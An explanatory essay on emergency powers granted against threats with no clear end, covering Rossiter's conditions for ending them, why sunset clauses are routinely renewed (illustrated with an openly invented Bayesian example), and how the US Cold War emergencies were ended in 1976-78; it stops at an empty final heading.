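# Emergency powers against threats that never clearly end, from the Cold War to AI

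## What is an emergency with no end condition?

Emergency powers are powers that a government may use only during a recognised emergency. According to *National Emergency Powers*, a report to Congress (Relyea 2005), a US president may use such laws to seize property, take control of transport and communications, restrict travel, send troops abroad and institute martial law. When people who live under limited government accept such powers, they do so on the understanding that the danger will pass and the powers will end with it. For some dangers, though, nobody can say what would count as the end.

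### The ordinary model

In the traditional model of emergency powers, government runs under its ordinary laws until a danger arises that those laws cannot handle fast enough. Officials then use exceptional powers, which lapse when the danger passes, and normal government resumes. This model rests on what Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, calls the "assumption of separation", the belief that people can keep emergency and normality apart. Gross thinks the assumption mostly fails, but he finds it in every traditional constitutional theory of emergencies, even the strict one under which a crisis does not change the law. Refusing to bend the rules is easier to sustain when crises are short, and it looks more utopian to people the longer they live under threat.

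A declaration is the formal act by which an official or a legislature recognises an emergency. Many American emergency powers are "stand-by" powers, which lie dormant until the president makes a declaration. An end condition is a stated fact, date or decision that ends the emergency and the powers that depend on it. A sunset clause makes a law or power expire on a set date unless it is renewed, meaning extended past that date. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, under which American presidents could control wages and prices, expired automatically in 1974. Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act of 1922 was meant to last a year, but legislators renewed it annually until 1928, extended it for five years and then made it permanent. Making it permanent was an example of normalisation, the process by which exceptional powers become accepted practice or permanent ordinary law.

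A flood fits the model about as well as anything does. The river rises, the authorities close roads and order people out of their homes, the river falls, and the people go back. Nobody knows beforehand which day the water will drop, but anyone can read the gauge. Some threats differ from a flood because there is no agreed description of the event that would end them. Not knowing the end date doesn't set them apart, since Relyea counts unknown duration among the characteristics of emergencies in general.

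War can also supply such an event. On 5 February 1917 President Woodrow Wilson proclaimed a national emergency over water transport, the first American proclamation of the kind that activates stand-by powers. The fighting stopped with the armistice of November 1918, and Congress terminated the emergency by statute on 3 March 1921, along with other wartime measures. The emergency outlasted the fighting by more than two years, but it still had a clear end. Everyone had seen the war stop, and Congress rather than the president ended the powers.

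The model is much older than these examples. Roman dictators held office for six months, and Rousseau approved of a short term that nobody could extend, because he thought that in such a crisis the state is soon lost or saved. Nearly everything in the model depends on that assumption. If the state can remain neither lost nor saved for forty years, six months is no longer a natural limit and becomes a date when somebody must decide whether to continue.

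### Rossiter's rules for ending

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter made the best-known modern attempt to write down the limits on emergency powers. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he argued that no form of government can survive if it "excludes dictatorship when the life of the nation is at stake". By constitutional dictatorship he meant, as Hilpert put it in a 1950 review of the book, delegating extraordinary powers to the executive to meet a crisis and returning them to the normal agencies once the government has met it. The return is part of the definition, so an arrangement that omits it is not a constitutional dictatorship.

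Rossiter attached eleven conditions, and the Supreme Court of the Philippines, in *G.R. No. 171396* (2006), set them all out when it had to judge a real emergency. Five of them concern ending:

- Nobody should begin a constitutional dictatorship without making specific provision for its termination (the third).
- Its measures should never be "permanent in character or effect" (the sixth).
- The decision to terminate it should never lie with whoever holds the powers (the ninth).
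- It should not extend beyond the crisis for which the government set it up (the tenth).
- As complete a return as possible to the earlier state of affairs must follow (the eleventh).

Under the second condition, whoever would hold the emergency powers cannot also make the decision to begin using them. The Court discusses two other scholars who proposed similar tests. Frederick Watkins wanted the period to be relatively short and Carl Friedrich wanted a strict time limit, and neither would let the holder of the powers judge whether they were needed.

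Some of these conditions are easier to meet than others when a threat has no recognisable end. A legislature can still satisfy the third by setting an end date, and the ninth by reserving to itself the decision to end the powers. It cannot apply the tenth, which depends on the crisis ending. Even under the ninth, moving the decision into other hands usefully removes the original decision-maker's self-interest, but it does not help the new one recognise when the threat has ended. Rossiter was more pessimistic about the eleventh condition, a full return to normal government, than its wording suggests. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Is America at Risk of "Constitutional Dictatorship"?* (2018), he held that no constitutional government had ever used emergency powers without some permanent alteration, always towards a stronger state. The full return was an ideal even in 1948, when the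 emergencies he had in mind were mostly wars and depressions. William Quirk, who introduced a later edition of Rossiter's book, thought that the premise of a rapid return to normal government had since disappeared.

Scholars have fairly objected to the word "dictatorship". Hilpert doubted that the United States had ever had one by Rossiter's own definition, except possibly during the first ninety days of the Civil War under Abraham Lincoln. Others have complained that the label implies a suspended constitution, when legislatures and courts in fact kept working. The objection does not weaken the conditions on ending, because a president can act under a statute, with Congress sitting and the courts open, and still hold powers that nobody has provided a way to end.

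In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson argues that the endings of emergencies so often go wrong because of how constitutions are drafted. Constitutions specify carefully who may declare an emergency and how, but contain far less about how it must end. Johnson calls the result an "exit problem". Germany is a partial counterexample. Its Basic Law recognises four kinds of emergency, and the power to end one lies mainly with the Bundestag, the elected chamber, subject to the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. This arrangement is close to Rossiter's ninth condition.

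Hilpert's remarks on the Weimar Republic suggest a different explanation. Article 48 of its constitution gave the German president emergency powers, and normal government never properly returned. Hilpert thought that the continuation of "the crisis" itself probably had more to do with this than any lack of forms and methods for restoring it. He makes the point in a single hedged sentence in a book review, and Johnson's comparison covers three countries, so neither is strong evidence. But the two explanations call for different remedies. Better drafting can supply a missing procedure for ending emergency powers, but it is far from clear that it can solve the problem when the crisis itself continues.

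### Three ways an end can be missing

"The emergency never ended" can describe three quite different situations, and much of the argument about permanent emergencies runs them together.

A continuing threat is a danger that remains possible, with no event that marks its end. Israel is the usual example. It has been under a declared emergency since its founding in May 1948, though Gross notes that the declaration was at first a transitional measure for the War of Independence only. The emergency outlasted that war because the prospect of another remained, and Johnson reports that one justification for the regular extensions is the view that Israel has been in a constant state of war. A long emergency can also acquire new reasons to continue that have little to do with danger. A second justification for Israel's extensions is that some directives are valid only while an emergency exists, so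 ending the declaration would end them too.

**The danger ends, but nobody can observe this.** When conspirators give up, they do not announce it, and the government sees the same thing it would see if they were waiting for a better moment. In February 2006 President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo of the Philippines proclaimed an emergency, citing defections in the military and an intelligence report of a growing alliance between soldiers and communist rebels. She lifted it by a second proclamation before the Supreme Court ruled in May. An outsider could hardly have known whether the plot was over by then. The Court declined to treat the case as closed, observing that there was no guarantee against another proclamation and that the press was already reporting one might follow if the May Day rallies turned violent. The president ended the emergency by decision, without being able to observe the end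 of the danger, which shows that an end condition does not have to be a fact about the threat.

**The end is observable, but nobody with authority will declare it.** In March 1970 President Richard Nixon declared a national emergency over a strike by postal workers. The strike ended within days, and anyone could see it was over because the mail was arriving. But the declaration was still in force in the mid-1970s, and so was the one Franklin Roosevelt had used to close the banks for a few days in March 1933. Gross counts four such American emergencies in force at once, the oldest more than forty years old. While they lasted, the government could use some 470 provisions of federal law that Congress had meant only for emergencies.

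Each situation needs a different remedy. Where the emergency has plainly ended but nobody has declared it over, it should be enough to give the decision to somebody else or set a date on which the emergency lapses unless it is renewed. Where the end is hidden, a new decision-maker would know no more than the old one, so somebody has to choose a substitute sign, such as a set number of quiet years, and accept that it may mislead. Where the danger continues, even perfect information would only confirm that it is still there. The government must keep the powers, give them up while the threat persists, or turn them into ordinary law and defend them as such.

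Outsiders have difficulty distinguishing an emergency that should have ended from one that may still be needed, and officials who want to keep their powers have an interest in blurring the difference. They can make a long emergency look more justified by describing the danger as hidden or continuing, and sometimes they will be correct. Critics may make the opposite mistake and assume that every long emergency is a refusal to give up power, when in some cases officials honestly do not know whether it is safe to stop.

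### The claim to be tested

The claim at issue is that if a threat has no recognisable end, authority granted "until it passes" is permanent authority under another name.

A government receives exceptional authority on condition that it gives the authority up when the threat has passed. In an emergency with no end condition, nobody can tell when the threat has passed, so this requirement never takes effect and the government keeps the authority until somebody removes it on other grounds.

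An emergency power is "permanent" here if it lasts until someone has the votes or the will to remove it, as ordinary law does. It need not be irrevocable, since a legislature can repeal any statute. Calling such a power "temporary" is objectionable because legislators granted it expecting it to lapse. They might have refused it, or demanded stronger checks, if the government had asked for it as ordinary law. In the cases Johnson describes, the promise that a power will be temporary now does little to limit how long it lasts.

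The claim is also limited to grants of authority whose only end condition is the passing of the threat. An expiry date, a court or a vote against it could end the authority while the threat remains, and the Philippine president ended hers without waiting for certainty. The claim therefore depends partly on history, and has more support if governments facing continuing threats nearly always renew expiring powers than if they sometimes let them lapse.

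One might also reply that a threat of this kind is not an emergency. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin, whom Relyea quotes, described emergencies as conditions without "enough of stability or recurrency" for a government to deal with them by rule. Relyea leaves natural disasters out of his account for this reason, since standing programmes already handle them, which makes even a flood a borderline case. By Corwin's test, a danger that has lasted for decades is surely stable enough for ordinary legislation. The reply has force, but a threat can last for decades and still change form faster than legislators can write rules for it. The reply also concerns what should follow if the claim is true more than whether the claim is true.

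The evidence comes from four cases. The Cold War lasted some four decades and ended publicly, so one can check what happened to the powers governments adopted to fight it. In the war on terror, which the United States began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the enemy has no capital to capture and no single leadership whose surrender would bind the rest. Climate change builds up slowly, and no single event will end the warming that has led some governments to declare an emergency. The danger from artificial intelligence (AI) changes with each generation of systems, and it is an open question whether anything, such as a technical result or a treaty, could ever show a government that the danger had passed.

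## Why do sunset clauses fail when the threat continues?

A legislature can set an end date for emergency powers even if nobody can recognise the end of the threat. A sunset clause is therefore the obvious reply to the claim that authority granted "until it passes" is permanent. But the date only determines when legislators must decide whether to renew the powers. To decide well, they still need some idea of whether the threat has passed.

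### What an expiry date changes

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent statutes differ legally only in their default rule. A permanent statute continues unless the legislature repeals it, and a temporary one ends unless the legislature extends it. But passing any law takes time, votes and bargaining, so the side that has to act is at a disadvantage, and Gersen thinks this small legal difference makes a large practical one.

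In the United States, the president's veto makes a permanent power harder to end than one with a sunset clause. Lauenroth (2025) explains in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that Congress must pass a new law to take back a permanent power. The president will almost certainly veto that law, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of both houses. Under a sunset clause, a simple majority can end the power by declining to renew it. The executive then has to justify keeping the power, as Lauenroth thinks it should. Elbridge Gerry argued similarly in the First Congress that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block a repeal.

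The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this rule because it would make legislators regularly reconsider the army and vote "in the face of their constituents". Gersen adds that temporary laws give legislators time to learn. Those who act just after a new danger appears know little about it and, like the public, tend to overestimate it. A few years later they should know more and fear should have subsided, so a second vote lets them correct the first. He therefore thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks especially well, and his main example is terrorism.

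Sunsets sometimes work. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the American government a crime, expired on 3 March 1801, and Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* notes that this was the last day of John Adams's presidency. The federal ban on certain assault weapons lapsed after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. So a law can expire by default when enough legislators are content to let it go.

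Counterterrorism is a harder test for sunset clauses. When John Ip and other legal scholars studied the subject in the early 2010s, they had a decade of renewals to examine. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, concluded that the results had not matched Congress's high expectations. She blames the president's outsized role in counterterrorism policy and some inaccurate assumptions about how the world will change before a law expires. Five years after a flood, legislators will find that the water has receded, but with a continuing threat they may find much the same situation as before, even after five years without an attack.

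### Why quiet years are weak evidence

Suppose a government has held special powers for ten years and there has been no attack. Supporters can say that the powers are working, and opponents can say that the danger has gone. Both explanations fit the evidence. Supporters can also point to attacks elsewhere. In 2005 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, cited the recent bombings in London as a reason to renew expiring powers in the United States. The argument had some merit, since an attack in London is some evidence about the danger in New York. But if attacks abroad count in favour of renewal and quiet at home hardly counts against it, legislators will seldom see evidence for letting the powers lapse.

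An example shows how far this can go. All its numbers are invented and describe no real threat.

- The odds that the threat persists start even.
- If it persists, the chance of an attack in any year is 20% without the powers and 5% with them.
- If it has passed, there are no attacks either way.

Let *q* be the chance of a quiet year if the threat persists, which is 0.95 with the powers and 0.80 without them. A run of *n* quiet years then has probability *q*ⁿ if the threat persists, and is certain if the threat has passed. Because the odds start even, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

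P(passed) = 1 / (1 + *q*ⁿ)

After ten quiet years, the probability that the threat has passed is 63% if the powers were in force (*q*ⁿ is about 0.60) and 90% if they were not (*q*ⁿ is about 0.11). A quiet decade is much weaker evidence that the threat has passed when the powers are in force, because they make quiet fairly likely even if the enemy is still there.

Whether 63% is enough depends on the stakes. Count one more year of the powers as a cost of 1, and an attack as a cost of *L*. Renewing for another year is worthwhile as long as:

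(1 − P(passed)) × (0.20 − 0.05) × *L* > 1

If an attack is 100 times as bad as another year of the powers, legislators should renew them while the probability that the threat persists is above one in 15. The probability takes 52 quiet years to fall that low. If an attack is 10,000 times as bad, the cut-off is one in 1,500, and reaching it takes 143 quiet years. So in this example, a legislature that followed the evidence would renew the powers for at least half a century, even if nobody panicked, lied or wanted power for its own sake.

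The calculation treats each year separately, so it ignores what legislators could learn by letting the powers lapse. They would learn about as much from 12 quiet years without the powers as from 52 with them. But they would have to accept a higher risk of an attack while they waited, and few would likely defend that to voters as an experiment.

The more effective emergency powers are, the harder it is to tell from quiet years whether the threat has passed. If the powers cut the yearly chance of an attack from a continuing threat to 1%, ten quiet years raise the probability that the threat has passed only from 50% to 53%. With perfect powers, it would stay at 50% however long the quiet lasted. Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, describes a general version of this problem. Older theories justify crisis government after the fact, because people experienced a danger and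 approved of the measures that stopped it. A government that successfully acts on a forecast prevents the emergency that would have justified its actions. Slate is mainly concerned with risks to whole societies, where nobody can safely wait for the danger to appear first. A renewal vote raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since legislators would see the same quiet years whether the powers had worked or had been unnecessary.

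The example overstates how well sunsets work in one respect, because it assumes that a threat that has passed never returns. Suppose instead that such a threat has a 1% chance of returning in any year. With the original powers in force, the probability that the threat is present would then never drop below 20%, however long the quiet lasts, because the chance of a return offsets the evidence from each quiet year that the threat has passed. That is well above the 6.7% cut-off, so renewal would look right every time. This version is probably the closest the example comes to a continuing threat.

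### What changes if failed attacks can be seen

The evidence improves if people can also observe attacks that fail. Suppose the enemy attempts attacks equally often with or without the powers, and the powers foil three attempts in four. A year now counts as quiet only if it had no attack and no known foiled attempt. If every foiled attempt becomes known, *q* falls to 0.80 even while the powers are in force. If only half of them do, *q* is 0.875.

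| Foiled attempts that come to light | Probability that the threat has passed after ten quiet years | Quiet years before lapse looks right, attack 100 times as bad | Quiet years before lapse looks right, attack 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 52 | 143 |
| Half | 79% | 20 | 55 |
| All | 90% | 12 | 33 |

Full observation also helps when a threat can return. It lowers the minimum probability that the threat is present from 20% to 5%, which is just under the cut-off for renewal if an attack is 100 times as bad as another year of the powers. But a genuine foiled attempt proves that the threat has not passed, and renewal is then clearly right in this example.

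These gains depend on the powers stopping attempts that people can count. If the powers deter the enemy from trying, there are no attempts to count, and the first row of the table applies. The officials who announce foiled plots often want to keep the powers, so the public has reason to ask what they count as a plot.

Still, a legislature that cannot tell whether a threat has passed can sometimes tell whether a power is useful. Common Dreams (2015), a progressive news site, reported that a presidential review board and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had both found that the American government's mass collection of phone records had never stopped a terrorist attack in more than ten years. Common Dreams was campaigning against the programme, but it was citing official bodies. Unless the programme deterred attacks, either there were few plots to find or it could not find them,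 and both explanations weaken the case for keeping it.

Australia's parliament renewed a power to detain people even after being told that nobody had shown it was needed. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) describes how, in 2003, Parliament let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, obtain warrants to question people under compulsion and to detain them for up to seven days. The law was to expire after three years, which the leader of the opposition called a "test run". At the end of that period, a parliamentary committee recommended a further sunset of five years, but Parliament chose ten. In 2012 Bret Walker, the official who independently monitored such laws, reported that the questioning power was effective and worth keeping, but that nobody had shown him any scenario, real or hypothetical, in which detention was the only way to achieve its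 purpose. Two years later, before the next scheduled review, Parliament extended both powers to September 2018, citing the situation in Iraq and Syria. As of August 2016, ASIO had never asked to detain anyone.

A lack of evidence cannot explain this, because thirteen years in which an agency never asks to use a power are much less ambiguous than quiet years.

### Who gets the blame

Blame is a better explanation. If a legislator lets a power lapse and an attack follows, voters can connect the attack to the vote. With the invented numbers, one in four of those attacks would have happened even with the powers in force, but nobody could tell which ones, so the legislator would be blamed for all of them. If the legislator instead renews a power that is no longer needed, voters can't tell that the renewal was unnecessary, because they would also see nothing happen if the power were essential.

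A needless renewal harms other people, such as those whom the government watches or questions without good reason, but it may do almost no harm to the legislator. In the formula, this has the same effect as making *L* enormous. Every hundredfold increase in *L* adds about ninety quiet years to the wait, and if a needless renewal does the legislator no harm at all, no number of quiet years is enough.

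Lauenroth agrees that fear of the political consequences drives Congress. During the American air campaign in Libya, he notes, senior congressional leaders broadly agreed with the campaign in private, challenged it in public and refused to take up a bill to authorise it. He sees a sunset clause as a remedy because it turns doing nothing into a decision. But it is far from clear that frightened legislators will make a better decision when forced to make one. A sunset clause makes them vote on a subject they could avoid under a permanent law, and the politically safe vote is to renew.

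The law that would apply after a lapse also matters. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and finds that renewal depends on the permanent policy and whether certain key legislators can accept it, not on the temporary policy. In counterterrorism, the permanent policy is often the law that was in force when the last attack happened. Few legislators will want to defend returning to it, even if the attack succeeded because of some other gap or bad luck.

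Renewal can also take very little effort. Some British counterterrorism powers continue only if both Houses of Parliament approve an order. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018), this kind of approval requires a debate, but in practice the review often falls short of a proper assessment of the law. Sometimes there is no debate. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) records that on 31 October 2016 the House of Commons agreed without debate to continue the Home Secretary's power to place restrictions on suspected terrorists, six weeks before it was due to expire.

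The asymmetry does not always hold. After it emerged that FBI staff had misused Section 702, a foreign surveillance power, many people were alarmed and some called for Congress to revoke it. Legislators might then have to explain a vote to renew it. In April 2024 Congress let the power run past its expiry date, then renewed it early the next morning.

### Getting used to the powers

Gersen's argument about learning assumes that fear fades. Gross (2020), in *Emergency's Challenges*, gives several reasons why fear of terrorism fades slowly. People judge an event to be likely when they can easily picture it, and the images of September 2001 were exceptionally powerful. Official warnings and changes in the alert level kept reminding people of them. People also tend to stop considering how likely an outcome is when it is dreadful enough. A legislature that reviews emergency powers after five years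 may therefore find the public not much calmer than before.

*We Are Already in a State of Emergency* (Kleinfeld, 2017) summarises work by the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, who compared emergencies in many countries. She repeatedly found that legislatures and the public pay close attention to exceptional measures at first, then get used to them. The measures become part of ordinary law and the benchmark for what is normal. Kleinfeld's American example is the Patriot Act of 2001, where Congress later made most of the expiring clauses permanent.

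Agencies also adapt to a power by training staff and writing procedures around it, and new rules come to depend on it. Gross describes a "piling up" of emergency rules, each made to regularise the last, until the system relies on them and has lost some of its ordinary supports. Ending the power then means rebuilding whatever it replaced, so the agency has an honest reason to oppose a lapse even if the threat has shrunk. In Gross's view, sunset clauses become "mere bumps" on the road to normalisation. *Snoozing Democracy* (Kouroutakis and Ranchordás, 2016) makes a related argument about economic crises as well as wars. Sunset clauses are used to suspend ordinary law for a limited time, but Kouroutakis and Ranchordás write in a summary of the article that the suspension often outlasts the crisis.

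Even when a temporary law lapses, people may not completely undo the changes they made to adapt to it. *After the sunset* argues that such a law can keep affecting how people comply after it expires, including in ways that never depended on enforcement. Hypothetically, a bank that has spent ten years reporting certain customers might well keep reporting them.

A writer in National Review, opposing the Patriot Act sunsets, challenged critics to name one provision that was proper only as a reaction to a crisis. The challenge is fair, because if a power would be reasonable in normal times, legislators should pass it as ordinary law with no expiry date. But they should then also judge it as ordinary law, without the promise that it will soon expire. That is harder by the time of a renewal vote, because they have had years to get used to the power.

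### Is there really a ratchet?

Many of these scholars think of emergency power as a ratchet, which turns easily towards more power and hardly ever back. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), object that this theory lacks a mechanism. Powers grow in a crisis for obvious reasons, but the theory must also explain why the same political system cannot shrink them afterwards, when voters, courts and rival parties may all have reason to want this.

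The legal scholar Neal Katyal, whom Lauenroth quotes, offers one possible explanation. A president reads a vague statute broadly, the courts defer to that reading, and the president then uses the veto to stop Congress from narrowing the law. Katyal calls this a "ratchet-and-lock" scheme. It is quite a good reply to Posner and Vermeule for permanent statutes, but it doesn't explain why legislators renew laws with sunset clauses, because a president cannot veto an expiry.

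The weak evidence of quiet years, the asymmetry of blame and adaptation to the powers can fill that gap, so Posner and Vermeule's objection is too strong where the threat continues. But these mechanisms mostly explain why powers persist, and a ratchet also requires the powers to grow. There is some sign of growth in Australia. Walker recommended nine changes to the questioning power, six of which would have constrained it. By 2016 Parliament had adopted one of those six, a narrow one, and two of the other three, including one that dropped the rule that questioning must be a last resort. One statute in one country is not enough to establish a general tendency.

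Other defenders of sunsets argue instead that an expiry date is useful even when Congress renews the power. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that expiry dates force Congress to legislate and its members to learn about secret programmes. Human Rights First (2022) claims that Congress has refined its main post-2001 counterterrorism statutes at each sunset date, and the Cato Institute, which is more critical of those statutes, credits the process with some "judicious improvements". Their best example is the USA Freedom Act of 2015, in which Congress restricted the collection of phone records just after the underlying power had expired. But Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* points out that Congress had already renewed that power seven times. It argues that the reform required both the expiry date and Edward Snowden, the contractor who had leaked details of the programme two years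 earlier. On this account, the sunset gave Congress an occasion to act on information that had come from the leak.

That matters because the reply depends heavily on disclosure. Before the 2005 renewal, the Justice Department had still not provided the comprehensive report Congress had requested on the expiring provisions, according to FindLaw's *The Important but Flawed USA Patriot Act*. Gersen found a similar problem outside government. After the 2001 attacks, Congress agreed to share insurers' terrorism losses for three years. Industry witnesses said that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable, unlike natural disasters, but did not emphasise that private insurers had not consistently covered natural disasters without government help either. Under the theory, these witnesses should have been more candid because they expected to return for a renewal. Gersen admits that their behaviour is "something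 of an embarrassment", and he gives temporary legislation a mixed review overall. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, is more sceptical and denies that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

Sunset clauses may also do harm that offsets whatever they achieve when renewed. Berman argues that legislators who insist on an expiry date make it easier to pass laws that go too far, because the date reassures people who would otherwise have objected. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, report that this is commonly called the "spoonful of sugar" that helps bad legislation through. Lauenroth replies that critics have mistaken a correlation for a cause, since frightened legislatures pass sweeping laws with or without expiry dates. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks, might well have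 passed without one. The causal link is clearer in Australia, because Blackbourn and McGarrity report that the ASIO law could count on support from both main parties only once it had a sunset clause. If the opposition had held out for narrower powers instead, Australia might have had a better law from the start, without relying on a later parliament to let it expire.

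## What happened to the emergency powers of the Cold War?

On 16 December 1950, with American troops fighting in Korea, President Harry Truman proclaimed a national emergency. According to the National Archives' *Presidential Proclamation 2914*, he chose this over a state of war because he hoped to limit the conflict to the Korean peninsula. But the danger he described extended beyond Korea, so an armistice there could not end it. He named "world conquest by communist imperialism" as the enemy's goal and called for defences strong enough to repel "any and all threats" to national security. He set no expiry date and mentioned no event that would end the emergency.

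At first the proclamation changed little. The New York Times' *president proclaims a national emergency* (1950) reported that most of the powers the proclamation activated were nominal or concerned particular facilities, though a few were extensive, such as the power to take back airfields and plants built during the Second World War. Congress had already given Truman the most critical powers for mobilising industry in the Defense Production Act earlier that year. The proclamation mattered more later, when officials found other uses for it.

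### An emergency for general use

The fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953. The following year, the Navy cancelled a private operator's lease on an Illinois airfield because the Army wanted the land for missiles. The lease allowed cancellation during a national emergency, and the Navy cited the one Truman had proclaimed. The Supreme Court accepted the argument, as Slater (1977) recounts in *The National Emergencies Act of 1976*, a study of how agencies and courts relied on old emergencies. Other courts relied on the same proclamation to uphold a conviction for financial dealings with Communist China and the deportation of a man who had stayed abroad to avoid military training.

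Some Americans who wanted to visit Cuba argued that Truman's emergency concerned Korea and had ended. A federal court replied that Truman had found a threat of world conquest, and objected that limiting the emergency to Korea would force presidents to issue a new proclamation for every new crisis. But each proclamation would have required a president to explain what the danger was and why ordinary law could not meet it, which no president had to do for more than two decades under Truman's wording.

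By the late 1960s some uses of emergency powers had little to do with communism. President Lyndon Johnson drew on them in 1968 to restrict American investment abroad, because more money was leaving the country than coming in. In February 1971 President Richard Nixon used Truman's emergency to suspend the Davis-Bacon Act, which governs wages on federal construction projects. When fire threatened a large collection of government personnel records, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, quickly rented safe space above the normal price limit. It could do this only because the limit did not apply in a national emergency. An agency official told a House hearing that the emergency had been real, but conceded that "it did not relate to Korea".

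The Defense Department was franker. It told Congress in 1975 that many of the powers had seemed extraordinary in 1950, but that experience had shown it needed them in its daily operations. An agency that benefited from emergency powers had come to treat them as normal. The department may well have been right that it needed flexible contracting rules, but an official of the General Services Administration admitted that permanent legislation would have been better.

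Judges offered little resistance. In 1962 a federal court in California threw out a prosecution under gold regulations that depended on the 1950 emergency, objecting that a president should not be able to create crimes by fiat. A later decision overruled that ruling within three years. In 1972 Justice William Douglas, dissenting from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case, doubted that many lawyers, let alone ordinary people, knew the emergency was still in effect, although it could expose them to criminal charges. A Treasury official told Congress that the government needed only "a legal emergency on the books", not hostilities or the prospect of them.

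### How Congress found the emergencies

Senators knew little more than the public. In 1971 Charles Mathias, a Republican from Maryland, proposed a study of what would happen if Truman's emergency ended, which he and his colleagues believed was the only one in force. The Senate set up a special committee of four Democrats and four Republicans, which began work in January 1973 under Mathias and Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The committee soon discovered that the banking and postal-strike emergencies were also still in force, as was another that Nixon had declared in August 1971 over trade and the dollar.

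Nobody in either branch of government had a complete list of the powers that these emergencies activated. The committee's staff searched a computerised copy of federal law, kept at an Air Force facility in Colorado, for phrases such as "national emergency" and "invasion". The search produced several thousand results, which the staff sorted by hand into 470 significant provisions (Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers, 1976).

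*Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973), published by the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency before it changed its name, concluded that a president could use these provisions together to rule without normal constitutional processes. That was the most a president could have attempted, and most of the provisions had gone unused. The committee's account of how the powers accumulated is better supported. It found that Congress had granted them by ordinary votes, often in a hurry, and rejected the idea that presidents had seized them. In 1933, for example, the two houses debated Roosevelt's emergency economic measures for a total of eight hours, with one copy of the bill on the floor.

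Congress acted on emergency powers in the 1970s, after ignoring them for twenty years, because legislators had begun to fear the person who held them. The committee traced its interest to the Vietnam War and the American incursion into Cambodia in 1970, when a president had sent troops to fight without a declaration of war. Slater points out that presidents did not need to declare an emergency over Vietnam, because Truman's was still available. The Watergate scandal then drove Nixon from office in August 1974. In *Ending Emergency Government*, Church (1975) wrote that the abuses revealed by Watergate should make people worry about emergency powers, which he compared to a loaded gun lying around the house.

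### The end of the powers in 1978

The Senate passed a bill without dissent in 1974, but it died in the House, which was busy with Nixon's impeachment. The House passed a second version in September 1975 by 388 votes to 5, and President Gerald Ford signed it as the National Emergencies Act (NEA) on 14 September 1976. The act also set procedures for declaring, reviewing and renewing future emergencies.

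Under the act, powers that rested on the existing emergencies would end two years later, on 14 September 1978. The delay gave agencies time to ask for permanent laws to replace the powers they had come to depend on. Congress cut off the powers but left the four proclamations in place, because some senators feared that the Constitution might not allow it to end a president's declaration. Most of the statutes remained law, and any president could use them by declaring a new emergency.

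By then, the powers that Truman's proclamation activated had lasted almost 28 years, including about 25 after the Korean armistice. When they ended in 1978, the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear warheads and would last another 13 years, and the two Koreas had only a truce. This suggests that a legislature can end emergency powers while the threat they were granted to meet continues.

The committee argued that the danger had eased. In 1973 it cited détente, the relaxation of tension with the Soviet Union and China, along with the long truce in Korea and the American withdrawal from Indochina, and it concluded that no emergency then existed. Congress therefore considered whether the threat had changed before it ended the powers. But the threat had only eased, and détente collapsed after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. No president responded by proclaiming another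 general emergency against communism. Presidents and Congress handled the last, tense decade of the Cold War mostly with ordinary budgets, statutes and alliances.

Ending the powers was also easier than it looks. Fear of blame leads legislators to renew counterterrorism powers, but that fear was much weaker here because hardly anyone could have blamed a Soviet attack on the loss of special rules for leasing office space. After Watergate, legislators had more reason to fear blame for leaving the powers in place. The most important parts of American defence, such as the nuclear force and the alliance with Western Europe, did not depend on Truman's proclamation. If they had, 388 members of the House would probably not have voted to end the powers.

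The case gives some support to the claim that authority without an end condition is effectively permanent. The powers remained in force after the fighting stopped, the public forgot about them and their original purpose disappeared. Like ordinary laws, they lasted until enough legislators wanted to remove them. The main difference was that few people knew they existed, which made repeal less likely.

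The act exempted eight statutes because the executive considered them vital. Church said he had accepted these exceptions "with very considerable misgivings", to secure a unanimous Senate and the president's signature. The most important was the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which presidents had used to block trade with several communist countries and freeze their assets. When Congress reviewed it, Representative Jonathan Bingham asked an official which emergency currently supported its use. The official cited the 1950 emergency over the threat of communist aggression, and Bingham asked whether he was serious. The dissenting justices in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Regan v. Wald* quoted the exchange.

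In 1977 Congress limited the 1917 act to wartime and moved its peacetime powers into a new law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires a fresh declaration of emergency. But it made an exception for embargoes already in force. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion, Congress wanted to avoid a controversy over these embargoes, so it let the president extend them a year at a time by finding that this was in the national interest. The president does not have to find that an emergency exists. President Donald Trump made the latest extension on 20 August 2026, and it runs to 14 September 2027, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the Exercise of Certain Authorities* (2026). It applies to Cuba, now the only country under such restrictions according to Xinhua's *Cuba condena prórroga de sanciones de EEUU hasta septiembre de 2027* (2026).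 A small part of the legal structure built on the emergency of 1950 is therefore still in force more than thirty years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### What outlasted the Soviet Union

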